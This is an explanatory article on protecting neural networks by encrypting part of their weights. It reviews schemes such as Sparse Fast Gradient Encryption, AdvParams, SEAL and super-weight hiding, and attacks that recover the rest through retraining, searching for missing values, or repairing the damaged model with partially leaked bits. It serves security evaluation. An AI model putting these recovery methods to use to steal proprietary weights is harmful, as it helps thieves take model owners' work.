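# Encrypting only part of a neural network's weights, and attacks that recover the rest

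## Why encrypt only part of a model, and how protection is measured

Partial encryption protects a trained neural network by encrypting some of its weights and leaving the rest readable. The aim is to make the readable weights useless to a thief while slowing the model less than full encryption would. Hardware researchers proposed it for image classifiers starting around 2019, and others have since applied it to large language models. An obvious attack is to read the unencrypted weights and train replacements for the encrypted ones.

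### Weights, and where an adversary can read them

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products, usually applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the resulting number to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and their connections, is chosen before training, and for many models it is public. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) treats "weights" and "parameters" as near synonyms and gives a range of millions to billions of them for networks at the time. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops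 the Claude models.

Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pre-training on a large amount of general data produces a base model, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Many proprietary models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model that anyone can download, so a thief may have a model similar to the target before obtaining any of its secret weights. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the ability to query the other model, not access to its weights, and it can work with little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models.

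Weights can stay encrypted on disk, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Accelerators, the processors that run neural networks, have little memory on the chip itself, so the weights sit in separate memory chips and cross a connection called the memory bus whenever the accelerator needs them. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes how the owner of a self-driving car could take the computer apart, attach a probe to the bus and record the model as it passes. On a phone or laptop, the owner may not need a probe, because whoever controls the operating system can read ordinary memory. In data centres, common serving software keeps weights in large unbroken stretches of accelerator memory and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order (*CloakLM*, 2026), and someone with access to the same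 hardware might be able to copy them.

### Why a designer would stop short of encrypting everything

Full encryption would close these routes, but every known form of it slows the model down. An encryption engine built into the accelerator can decrypt each block of weights as it arrives, but Zuo and colleagues found that such engines handle far less data per second than a graphics processor's memory bus delivers, so the processor has to wait. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model inside one can slow it by up to 50 times on the user devices it considers. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, so the weights would never need to be exposed, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged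 in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the scale and speed required. A designer who encrypts a tenth of the weights hopes for about a tenth of the slowdown.

The case for encrypting only part of a model rests on the idea that some weights matter much more than others. Each scheme has a selection rule for choosing which weights to hide, for example by their size or layer. The share of weights it hides is the encrypted fraction, and the weights it leaves readable are the plaintext remainder. Some schemes also obfuscate the remainder, disguising it with a reversible change that takes little compute, such as shuffling or rescaling the weights. There is less reason to use these schemes on hardware that can shield a whole model and still run it quickly. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors have built-in support for confidential computing, and Zhou, Li and colleagues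 (2026) exclude such processors from their analysis in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

Selective encryption has also been studied in federated learning, where the aim is to protect the training data, not the model's weights. Many participants train a shared model and send one another gradients, which are proposed changes to its weights. An eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct private training data from these gradients. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, study encrypting only the most revealing gradients. They assume the eavesdropper already knows every weight of the model.

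### What the adversary has

The model under protection is called the victim model, and the adversary wants a working copy of it, called the substitute model. Zhou and colleagues state that their attacker wants a model that performs comparably to the victim and does not need every parameter to match. One motive is commercial theft. Zuo and colleagues add that a good copy helps an adversary craft slightly altered inputs that fool the original.

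Papers usually assume that the adversary knows the architecture and has the exact values of the unencrypted weights. Zuo and colleagues grant the architecture as a precaution, because memory access patterns can reveal it. The adversary can also query the victim, but papers differ on what the queries return. Zhang and colleagues allow only the final label, which is all that the 24 Android apps they checked returned. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, allow the adversary to see much more. Their hidden layers run in a secure device and pass results to readable layers on the customer's own machines, so the adversary sees both the hidden layers' output and the model's full answers.

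With these materials, the adversary builds a network of the same architecture, copies in the known weights, and fills the gaps with random numbers or the corresponding weights of a public base model. The adversary then queries the victim model and trains the network to reproduce its answers. Zuo and colleagues hold the known weights fixed during this training and adjust only the missing ones. Huang and colleagues try this method, as well as training all the weights together and training the replacement layers directly on the outputs of the hidden layers.

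The recovery budget is the data, queries and computation available to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, keep it small, with labelled examples equal to at most about 1 per cent of the victim's training set. Huang and colleagues use attack sets of 51,000 to 500,000 examples.

### Three tests of protection

Papers on partial encryption support their security claims with three kinds of evidence, and they are not interchangeable.

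The removal test checks whether the model still works without the encrypted weights. It usually does not, because each layer feeds the next, so damage in a few places spreads and can reduce the output to guesswork. When the model fails, a casual copier who runs the file unchanged gains nothing. But the test measures damage before any attempt at repair, and retraining can sometimes undo that damage. Zuo and colleagues cite pruning work in which researchers deleted weights and regained the original accuracy by retraining. Those were the smallest weights in the network, so the result does not carry over directly to a scheme that hides the largest.

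Huang and colleagues give a reason for using a removal score in place of a full attack. They fill the hidden layers with random values, measure the model's average error on 1,500 samples before any retraining, and take a high error to mean that recovery will be hard. They reason that the error after retraining equals the error before it plus a correction that depends on how far training moves the weights. They argue that the weights move little in a very large network with comparatively little attack data, so the correction should be small. This last inference is doubtful, because fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour a great deal while moving its weights very little. A high error before retraining is therefore weak evidence on its own that recovery will be hard, though the score may still rank one choice of layers against another. Huang and colleagues also run the retraining attacks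 themselves.

The exact-recovery test is whether the adversary can work out the encrypted values. Breaking the cipher is infeasible in practice, but the adversary may be able to calculate the weights without breaking it. A layer computes Y = XW, where X holds the inputs, W the weights and Y the outputs. Someone who sees the unencrypted X and Y for enough independent inputs can solve for W, even if it contains thousands of weights. Zuo and colleagues therefore also encrypt the inputs that are multiplied by the encrypted weights.

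A scheme that fails this test has failed completely, but passing it proves much less, because many other settings of the weights give the same behaviour as the original values. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves almost every number in the two weight tables but leaves what the network computes exactly the same. Any of these settings would be enough for a thief, as would one that comes close to the same behaviour.

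The remaining test, retraining, measures whether an adversary who starts from the unencrypted weights ends up any better off than one who never had them. In the white-box baseline, the adversary holds every weight and so matches the victim's score. In the black-box baseline, the designer has encrypted everything, and the adversary can only query the model and train on its answers. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the black-box result as the best protection any partial scheme can offer, since hiding weights does not stop distillation. The black-box adversary and the one with the unencrypted weights must have the same budget and the same public base model. If the black-box adversary starts from random numbers while the other starts from a downloaded model, the comparison wrongly attributes the download's benefit to the unencrypted weights.

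Only the retraining test bears on whether the model's capability is safe. A scheme that passes it also passes the other two tests, because if the remainder worked well without repair, or if the adversary could solve for the hidden values, the substitute would beat the black-box baseline. Passing the other two does not guarantee passing the retraining test. Some papers are careful about which protection they claim. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for models on user devices, aims for "practical empirical resistance" to weight-recovery methods and limited fine-tuning, and disclaims formal cryptographic unrecoverability.

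### The recovered share

The result of a retraining test fits in one number:

recovered share = (substitute score − black-box score) ÷ (white-box score − black-box score)

A value of 0 means that the remainder was of no use to the adversary, and 1 means full recovery.

In a hypothetical case, a firm fine-tunes a public base model to sort insurance claims, and it sorts 90 per cent correctly. An adversary with the base model, 1,000 queries and none of the firm's weights reaches 50 per cent. The firm encrypts 20 per cent of the weights, and the model without them gets only 5 per cent right. But the adversary then uses the same 1,000 queries to retrain from the remaining weights and reaches 80 per cent. The recovered share is (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.75, so the adversary has gained three quarters of the advantage that full encryption would have denied them. If the firm encrypts 60 per cent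 of the weights instead and the adversary's retrained model reaches only 54 per cent, the recovered share falls to 0.1.

Published papers use other measures, and the same 80 per cent copy scores differently on each. Zhang and colleagues divide the copy's score by the black-box score, which gives 1.6. Huang and colleagues divide it by the victim's score, which gives 0.89, and compare that with the same ratio for a fully hidden model, here 0.56. Zhou and colleagues count an attack on a classifier as successful if the substitute comes within five percentage points of the victim. This attack fails by that rule, even though many thieves would find the copy useful.

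The recovered share can fall below 0 when the known weights, held fixed, interfere with retraining. A negative share indicates a poor attack, since an adversary could always discard the known weights and do as well as the black-box baseline. The share also becomes unreliable when the two baselines are close. If the black-box adversary in the insurance example had reached 87 per cent, one point of random variation in a training run would move the share by a third.

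### Why the budget belongs in the result

The outcome of a retraining test can depend on the attack and its budget. The black-box baselines on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show how much the budget may matter. Zuo and colleagues gave their adversary 5,000 images and let it generate 40,000 more to use as queries, and the black-box copy reached about 75 per cent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues allowed queries amounting to less than 1 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10. Their black-box copies scored between 15 and 24 per cent on three networks, even though they started from public pre-trained models. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the budgets are the most likely explanation for the gap. A substitute that scored 75 per cent would show no leak against the first baseline, but its recovered share would be about 0.7 against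 the second, using the figures for the ResNet-18 network.

A scheme is worth testing against adversaries who have enough data to replace the encrypted weights but too little to train an equally good model from scratch. With very little data, the adversary may be unable to replace the encrypted weights, so the unencrypted ones seem worthless. With a very large amount, a black-box adversary can train a model as good as the victim without the unencrypted weights, so giving the adversary more data does not always make a scheme look worse.

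Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, study a related problem, protecting models that outsiders can only query. They recommend stating separately how many queries the attacker may make and how many distinct prompts the attacker has, because an attacker can submit one good prompt many times. They leave the attacker's own computation out of the budget. That is reasonable for a small student model but much less so for an adversary who has to retrain a large language model with parts missing, so a recovery budget should also specify computation. Their case study also shows how easily a test can overstate a defence's strength. The defence makes a model's answers less useful as training material, and its published evaluation assumed an attacker who trained on those answers unaltered. Deleting the repetitive passages first, which took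 no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, raised the copy's accuracy well above the published figure.

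## Altering a few dozen weights in each layer

Changing a few well-chosen weights can stop a network from working. Two schemes for image classifiers, from 2019 and 2021, use this to encrypt less than 0.01% of the weights. Both do very well on the removal test, but one came with no retraining test and the other with a weak one. Later work on language models found that changing even a single weight out of billions can ruin the output.

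### Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption

*Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme designed for chips that compute inside non-volatile memory. Such memory keeps its contents when the power goes off, so a thief can read the weights without switching the device on. Decrypting the whole network at start-up and encrypting it again afterwards would take time and energy, and would wear out the memory, whose cells survive only a limited number of writes. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has about 138 million weights, and the chip would have to rewrite every one twice per session.

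Cai and colleagues wanted to disable the network by altering as few weights as possible. They estimated that finding these weights in VGG-16 by trial and error, testing groups of 1,000, would take about 399 days, so they used gradients instead. The loss function used in training, J, is high when the network's answers are wrong, and its gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Ordinary training uses the gradient to adjust weights so that the loss falls, while Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption uses it to adjust a few weights so that the loss rises.

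Write Θ for the weights and Δ for the changes to them. The designer's problem is to

maximise Σ J(Θ + Δ, x, y), summed over validation images x with labels y,

where Δ has at most N non-zero entries and none is larger than ε in size. The limit N holds down the cost, and ε keeps the altered weights from standing out. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so Cai and colleagues approximate one:

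1. Run the validation set through the trained network and add up the gradients, which gives one total per weight.
2. In each layer, pick the N weights with the largest totals, ignoring sign. In small layers, pick no more than 0.1 per cent of the weights.
3. Add ε to a chosen weight if its total is positive, and subtract ε if it is negative.
4. Store the location and sign of each change as the key.

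For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each weight's change times its gradient. Steps 2 and 3 make that sum as large as the limits allow. To decrypt, the chip flips the signs in the key and adds the changes again, which cancels the original changes.

The key that records the altered weights is small. In a network of L layers, each altered weight in a layer of M weights takes ⌈log₂ L⌉ + ⌈log₂ M⌉ + 1 bits to record the layer, the position within it and the sign, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ResNet-101, a classifier with about 101 layers, the layer number takes 7 bits. Its largest layers have 2,359,296 weights each, so a position takes at most 22 bits, and each altered weight takes at most 30 bits in total. With 20 weights per layer, the scheme alters about 2,020 of the network's roughly 44.5 million weights, so the key takes at most 2,020 × 30 = 60,600 bits, or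 about 7.6 kB.

The chip restores each layer just before using it and alters it again afterwards, so only one layer is intact at any moment. The delay comes mainly from the first layer, because the chip can restore later layers while earlier ones are still computing. In ResNet-101 the first layer has about ten altered weights, and restoring them takes about 4 microseconds on the slower of the two memory types considered. Cai and colleagues do not discuss an adversary who copies the memory at two different moments. Such an adversary could compare the copies and find the altered weights, along with their original values, in any layer that was intact in only one copy.

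### Failure and concealment

Altering the weights with N = 20 and ε = 0.1 cut ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, from 77.38 per cent to 0.144 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. VGG-16 was harder to break, but with N = 30 and ε = 0.2 its accuracy fell from 71.59 to 0.818 per cent. Among the ResNets, deeper versions failed after fewer changes per layer, probably because errors grow as they pass through more layers.

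An attacker sees a plausible number at every position in memory and must work out which ones are wrong. Cai and colleagues accept that an attacker who learned the locations of the altered weights could easily crack the encryption, since little would remain unknown beyond one sign per weight. Much of their security analysis therefore concerns hiding those locations. In ResNet-18, altered weights stayed within the normal range of values at ε = 0.1, but many became obvious outliers at ε = 0.5.

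They also report that the mean and spread of the weights barely changed in one ResNet-18 layer with N = 20 and ε = 0.2. That is weak evidence, because changing 20 of the layer's 147,456 weights could hardly move either figure. The weights' standard deviation is about 0.034, so each change is roughly six standard deviations. Most of the altered weights probably end up among the layer's most extreme values, so an adversary could start searching there.

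Cai and colleagues also tested the case where the attacker knows the selection rule. They recomputed the gradients on the altered network and counted how many altered weights ranked near the top of their layer. For ResNet-101, an average of 4.2 per cent appeared in the top 100 and 14.3 per cent in the top 1,000. The figures for VGG-16 were 16.4 and 40.8 per cent, so in a typical layer the top 1,000 would contain about 12 of the 30 altered weights. Cai and colleagues still consider the search hopeless, because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 weights from 1,000. But that figure matters only if the attacker has to find all 20 at once. Accuracy in their experiments fell gradually as they altered more weights, which suggests that an attacker could correct weights one at a time and keep each correction that lowers the loss.

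Cai and colleagues did not test an adversary who retrains the model. For ResNet-101, the adversary has the exact values of more than 99.99 per cent of the weights and knows the rest to within 0.1. The encryption step is a training step with its sign reversed, so ordinary training is a natural way to undo it. Without a retraining test, nobody can calculate a recovered share.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that the altered copies remain useful to an attacker. They used the copies to make adversarial examples, which are images meant to fool the original networks. The altered VGG-16 classified less than 1 per cent of images correctly, yet examples made with it cut the original's accuracy from 71.59 to 37.59 per cent. Examples made with the true weights cut it to 11.66 per cent. The researchers attribute the harm from the altered copies partly to characteristics that survive the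 encryption. Some of it would occur anyway, since adversarial examples often work across unrelated networks, and the experiment has no black-box baseline to separate the two effects.

### AdvParams and its three attacks

*AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of gradient but recalculates it after every change. The method uses 300 labelled images and works through a few randomly chosen layers. At each step it finds the weight with the largest gradient and shifts it by 7 per cent of the layer's full range of values, in the direction that raises the loss. It can shift the same weight repeatedly, up to a limit just inside the layer's normal range. It stops once the loss passes a set threshold, and the positions and sizes of the shifts form the key.

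Xue and colleagues disabled three small classifiers by altering between 23 and 48 weights in each, then tried three ways of repairing them. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| | Fashion-MNIST (DenseNet) | CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | GTSRB (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights altered | 23 of 329,677 | 47 of 850,864 | 48 of 23,398,080 |
| Original accuracy | 91.01% | 92.02% | 94.85% |
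| Accuracy after encryption | 10.36% | 10.86% | 6.94% |
| Best accuracy after pruning | 17.65% | 15.51% | 8.21% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 51.14% | 43.80% | 61.66% |
| Accuracy after adaptive attack | 56.28% | 62.03% | 63.92% |

The pruning attack is meant to remove the altered weights by deleting between 10 and 90 per cent of all weights, smallest first. It was unlikely to work because the encryption tends to push weights towards the ends of the normal range, so many altered weights would be among the last deleted. The attack also includes no retraining to repair the damage that pruning does.

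The fine-tuning attack is closer to what a thief would try. Xue and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of each test set (1,000 images for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy stayed well below the original, so they call the scheme robust, but accuracy was still rising on all three networks when they stopped. On Fashion-MNIST it rose from 44.02 to 51.14 per cent in the last ten epochs.

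The attack's first training steps may also have been too large. The encryption continues until the loss passes 12 or 15, depending on the dataset, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. A loss that high can produce very large steps, which would damage the intact weights along with the altered ones. A competent attacker would try smaller steps or cap their size. Xue and colleagues report only one version of the attack and do not give its learning rate, which controls step size. They also report no black-box baseline, so the recovered share is unknown.

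In the adaptive attack, an adversary who knows the method but not the key repeats the selection procedure on the altered network, calculates the shift that the formula would have produced, and subtracts it. This regained 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 63 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 65 per cent on GTSRB. Xue and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as low, but the attack involved no retraining and still beat fine-tuning on every network. Fine-tuning therefore probably did poorly more because it was a weak attack than because the remaining weights were useless. They did not try fine-tuning after the adaptive attack, when much of the damage has already been undone.

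The later *NNSplitter* (2023) takes the same approach. It reports that modifying 313 of a network's 28.14 million weights reduces the network's predictions to random ones. The information needed to restore the weights is kept in a TEE. The paper claims that attackers cannot improve the accuracy with "reasonable efforts", a phrase that does not specify how much effort an attacker may use.

### Super weights in language models

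Language models can be even more fragile. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent, close to the 30 per cent or so expected from guessing. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered the average score only to 69.22 per cent, so schemes that choose weights by size may encrypt many that matter little.

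Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and none has more than six. Super weights are usually in an early layer, in a table called the down projection, which turns a block's intermediate results into its output. The super weight multiplies an unusually large input to produce a very large output value, which connections that skip over later layers carry through the rest of the model. Without the super weight, the model assigns far too much probability to common words such as "the" and to punctuation such as commas. Restoring the large value without the weight recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the value accounts for only part of the effect.

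Later studies confirm the finding for some models but not all. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose several hundredfold or more in each. In five other models they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is one. Llama 3 8B collapsed under the first method and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was unharmed under the second, so the choice of method may explain the difference.

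Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed the candidate super weights in several of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. A scheme that hid a handful of weights in one of the others might fail even the removal test.

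The result of that test can also depend on the measure. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. But the model still answered 60.5 per cent of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3 per cent, so a thief who wanted a classifier could have used it without repairing it.

### Finding or relearning a missing number

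If a designer encrypts only the super weight and the adversary can see which number is missing, the adversary only has to find its value. Llama-type models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. At one second per trial, an adversary could test them all on a short text in about 18 hours. A coarse search would probably be enough, because the value does not have to be exact. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a factor other than 1 did slightly better than the original weight in each of the four models they report.

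If the designer replaces the weight with a false number instead of leaving a gap, the adversary also has to find its position. Yu and colleagues published the positions for common open models, and the two instruction-tuned models they examined had super weights in the same places as their base models, so the base model's value is a natural first guess. The adversary can also find the position by running one prompt through any intact relative of the model. Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts they tried. Even without a relative, the adversary should be able to identify the layer and column from the unusually large input, which arises before the super weight acts on it and so should still appear after the change. In Llama-7B that would leave 4,096 candidates.

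In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of transfer for sabotage. They look for vulnerable bits in a public language model, then flip the bits at the same positions in image-and-text models built on it. The effect varied with the method of choosing the bits, so knowing the base model helps an attacker but doesn't fully reveal which bits are vulnerable in the models built on it.

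The evidence on relearning is weaker. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning restored the super weight of Llama 2 7B to within 0.0001 of its original value. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which takes little compute and makes coordinated changes across whole weight tables. The paper gives this result in one sentence, with almost no experimental detail, so it deserves limited trust.

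Subramanian and colleagues found that the results of training depend heavily on which weights are trained. They started with an intact OLMo-1B that scored 60.65 per cent on the science questions. When they trained only its top-ranked super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, the score fell to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised the original score to 64.18 per cent, and LoRA raised it to 66.88. These experiments did not involve repairing a damaged model, but they suggest that an adversary who freezes the known weights and trains only the missing ones, as Zuo and colleagues' attacker does, could fail in cases where updating whole layers would work.

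An adversary may be able to repair a model without recovering the altered weights. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped one bit in Llama 3.2 3B, which cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 61.0 to 3.2 per cent. They then repaired the model without a clean copy or retraining. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. They scaled each block's output slightly up and down and measured the loss on questions with known answers. The loss changed far more for the damaged block than for the others, and 64 questions were enough to identify it. Switching that block off brought the score back to 51.0 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 69.0 to 3.9 per cent and recovered to 56.0.

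A scheme that hid that one weight would look almost perfect by the removal test, yet the repair regained more than 80 per cent of the lost score in the smaller model and 80 per cent in the larger. The repair depends on the damage being confined to one or two blocks. Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption alters weights in every layer, and an adversary cannot switch off every layer. The adversary would instead have to find the altered weights or retrain, starting from a network in which nearly every weight is already correct.

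## Encrypting the largest half of each layer

SEAL encrypts about half of the weights in most layers of an image classifier. Zuo and colleagues first described it in 2020 and published a shorter version in 2021 as *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*. Unlike the schemes that alter a few dozen weights per layer, SEAL was tested against retraining and compared with a black-box baseline, and the results determined how much to encrypt. Once SEAL encrypted 40 per cent or more of each layer, the attacker's copy was about as accurate as one trained without any of the victim's weights. But the attack could have been stronger, because it never adjusted the weights the attacker already had.

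### Choosing which rows to encrypt

SEAL mainly protects convolution layers, which make up most of the layers in common image classifiers. A convolution layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and produces another stack. In the first layer, the input channels are the red, green and blue values of the image. The layer has a kernel, a small table of weights, often 3 × 3, for each pair of input and output channels. To compute one output channel, the layer slides the matching kernel across each input channel and adds the results. If the kernels are laid out in a grid, with a row for each input channel and a column for each output channel, the kernels in each row multiply only that row's input channel.

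SEAL adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row, ranks the rows in a layer by this sum, and encrypts the rows with the largest sums. Other designs also select weights by size, protecting as little as the largest 1 per cent. Zuo and colleagues reason that rows with small sums have little influence on the output. The pruning work they cite supports this, but it does not show whether the small weights help an attacker relearn the large ones.

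### Hiding what passes between layers

The chip also writes each layer's results to external memory, where a probe can read them. SEAL encrypts the input channel that corresponds to each encrypted row, to stop an adversary from solving for the hidden weights, and leaves the other channels readable.

Zuo and colleagues illustrate the effect with two small consecutive layers. The first has weights a and turns the channels X₀ and X₁ into Y₀ and Y₁. The second has weights b and turns Y₀ and Y₁ into Z₀ and Z₁. SEAL encrypts the first row of a and the second row of b, so it also encrypts X₀ and Y₁. Zuo and colleagues assume it encrypts Z₀ too. Bold type marks everything hidden from the adversary.

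| Equation | What the adversary can work out |
|---|---|
| **X₀a₀₀** + X₁a₁₀ = Y₀ | The product X₀a₀₀ |
| **X₀a₀₁** + X₁a₁₁ = **Y₁** | Nothing new |
| Y₀b₀₀ + **Y₁b₁₀** = **Z₀** | Nothing new |
| Y₀b₀₁ + **Y₁b₁₁** = Z₁ | The product Y₁b₁₁ |

Encrypted channels multiply only encrypted weights, so the adversary learns at most the product of two unknowns. This makes exact recovery of the hidden weights much harder. Zuo and colleagues conclude that those weights are safe, but an adversary does not need exact recovery to steal the model.

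The readable channels could instead help with retraining. For every image the chip processes, a probe picks up about half of the channels between most layers. An adversary could train the copy to reproduce both those channels and the victim's final answers, much as Huang and colleagues trained replacement layers on the outputs of hidden ones. The attacker in SEAL's security test used only the final answers, even though the assumed probe would also have picked up the readable channels.

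The adversary may know the image that goes into the network and the answer that comes out, so the layers at either end need more protection. SEAL encrypts the first two convolution layers, the last convolution layer and the final layer in full, so it encrypts more than its nominal percentage. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the last convolution layer alone has 2.36 million. A nominal 50 per cent is therefore about 61 per cent of the network, and a nominal 20 per cent is about 37 per cent.

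### Retraining from the smaller weights

Zuo and colleagues tested SEAL on three classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They trained the victims on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave the attacker the remaining 5,000. The attacker generated 40,000 more using Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, which alters images in ways that strongly affect the copy's answers. This produces images near the boundaries where the victim switches from one answer to another. The victim then labelled the new images.

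The attacker trained only the missing weights, starting from random numbers. The attacker also knew that every hidden row must have a larger sum than any readable row in its layer, but using this fact in training did not improve the copies.

The victim models were about 94 per cent accurate and the black-box copies about 75 per cent. When SEAL encrypted 20 per cent of each layer, copies built from the readable weights averaged about 80 per cent, so the recovered share was (80 − 75) ÷ (94 − 75), or 0.26. When it encrypted 40 per cent or more, the copies had almost the same accuracy as the black-box copies, so the recovered share was close to 0. The accuracies are rounded, and an error of one point in a copy's score changes the share by about 0.05.

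A second test measured how useful the copies were for attacking the victim. For each copy, the researchers made 1,000 adversarial examples that all fooled the copy into giving a chosen wrong answer, then tested them on the victim. About 20 per cent of those made with black-box copies also fooled the victim. The rate was similar or lower when SEAL encrypted at least 50 per cent of each layer, but rose quickly when it encrypted less than 40 per cent. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose 50 per cent. The longer version of the paper reports a simulated slowdown of only 5 to 7 per cent at that setting.

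### Why freezing the known weights weakens the attack

Some of the copies built from readable weights were worse at fooling the victim than copies built without them. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the unimportant weights, held fixed, "may disturb the retrained model". The small weights were originally trained together with the large ones. Once random numbers replace the large weights, the small ones no longer fit, and training has to work around them. The result is therefore as much a reason to doubt the attack as a point in SEAL's favour.

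A better adversary would start from the known weights and then adjust every weight, known and missing. This can produce any network that retraining with the known weights frozen can, so its best possible fit to the training images is at least as good. The risk of overfitting is unlikely to be a strong reason for freezing here. More adjustable weights make it easier for a network to memorise its training images without learning the general pattern, but an attacker facing SEAL's 50 per cent setting on a ResNet-18 already has to train nearly 7 million missing weights.

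Zuo and colleagues report no free retraining, so their results don't show how much it would recover. Their 40 and 50 per cent figures are best read as minimums, because a stronger attack could show that a designer needs to encrypt more, but not that less is enough.

Known weights may be more useful when they form complete layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the attackers recovered the lower layers of a classifier by measuring a chip's power use. They kept those layers, reset the others to new starting values and retrained. They needed fewer images than an attacker starting from scratch to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their adversarial examples also fooled the victim more often when they had recovered more layers. An intact early layer gives the copy the same intermediate results as the victim, but SEAL leaves no convolution layer intact,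 so the copy's intermediate results are wrong from the start. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), which studies how to build a full network around partly recovered weights, similarly notes that accurately recovered parts do not necessarily produce a useful classifier.

### Training from partly known weights

*DeepSteal* (2021) describes a compromise between freezing known weights and letting them change. Its attacker has learned some of the bits in each weight. The victim models store every weight as an 8-bit number, in which the first bit gives the sign and each further bit halves the range of possible values. For example, if the first bit shows that a weight is between 0 and 127, the second narrows the range to 0 to 63 or 64 to 127.

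The attacker treats each weight according to how much is known about it:

- If all eight bits are known, the weight takes its exact value and stays frozen.
- If only the first bit or the first few are known, the weight starts at the midpoint of its possible range. Training can move it, but pays a penalty for moving it away from the midpoint, and any value that leaves the range goes back to the nearest limit.
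- If the first bit is unknown, the weight starts at random and training can move it freely.

Training then minimises

classification error + λ × Σ ‖W − M‖,

where W holds a layer's weights, M holds the midpoints, the sum runs over the layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the partly known weights. For the last few passes, around 40, the attacker drops the penalty and the range limits and trains in small steps.

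The attacker had 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, about 8 per cent of the training set. In the most extensive leak, the attacker knew the first bit of about 90 per cent of the weights and all the bits of 55 to 63 per cent. The table compares an attacker who used only the first bits with one who used all the leaked bits.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy | 72.68% | 72.59% | 70.90% |
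| Accuracy using first bits only | 88.65% | 89.42% | 79.84% |
| Accuracy using all leaked bits | 89.15% | 88.02% | 84.67% |
| White-box accuracy | 93.16% | 93.11% | 89.96% |
| Recovered share, first bits only | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Recovered share, all leaked bits | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

An attacker who used only the first bits, which make up about 11.5 per cent of all the bits in the network, still regained about 80 per cent of the possible advantage on both ResNets. The first bits helped even more with adversarial examples. Examples made with the black-box copy of ResNet-18 cut the victim's accuracy to 62.58 per cent, while those made with the first-bits copy cut it to 2.21 per cent. The attack recovered a similar share of the advantage, 73 per cent, on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. It raised accuracy there from 32.81 to 59.8 per cent, compared with the victim's 69.7 per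 cent.

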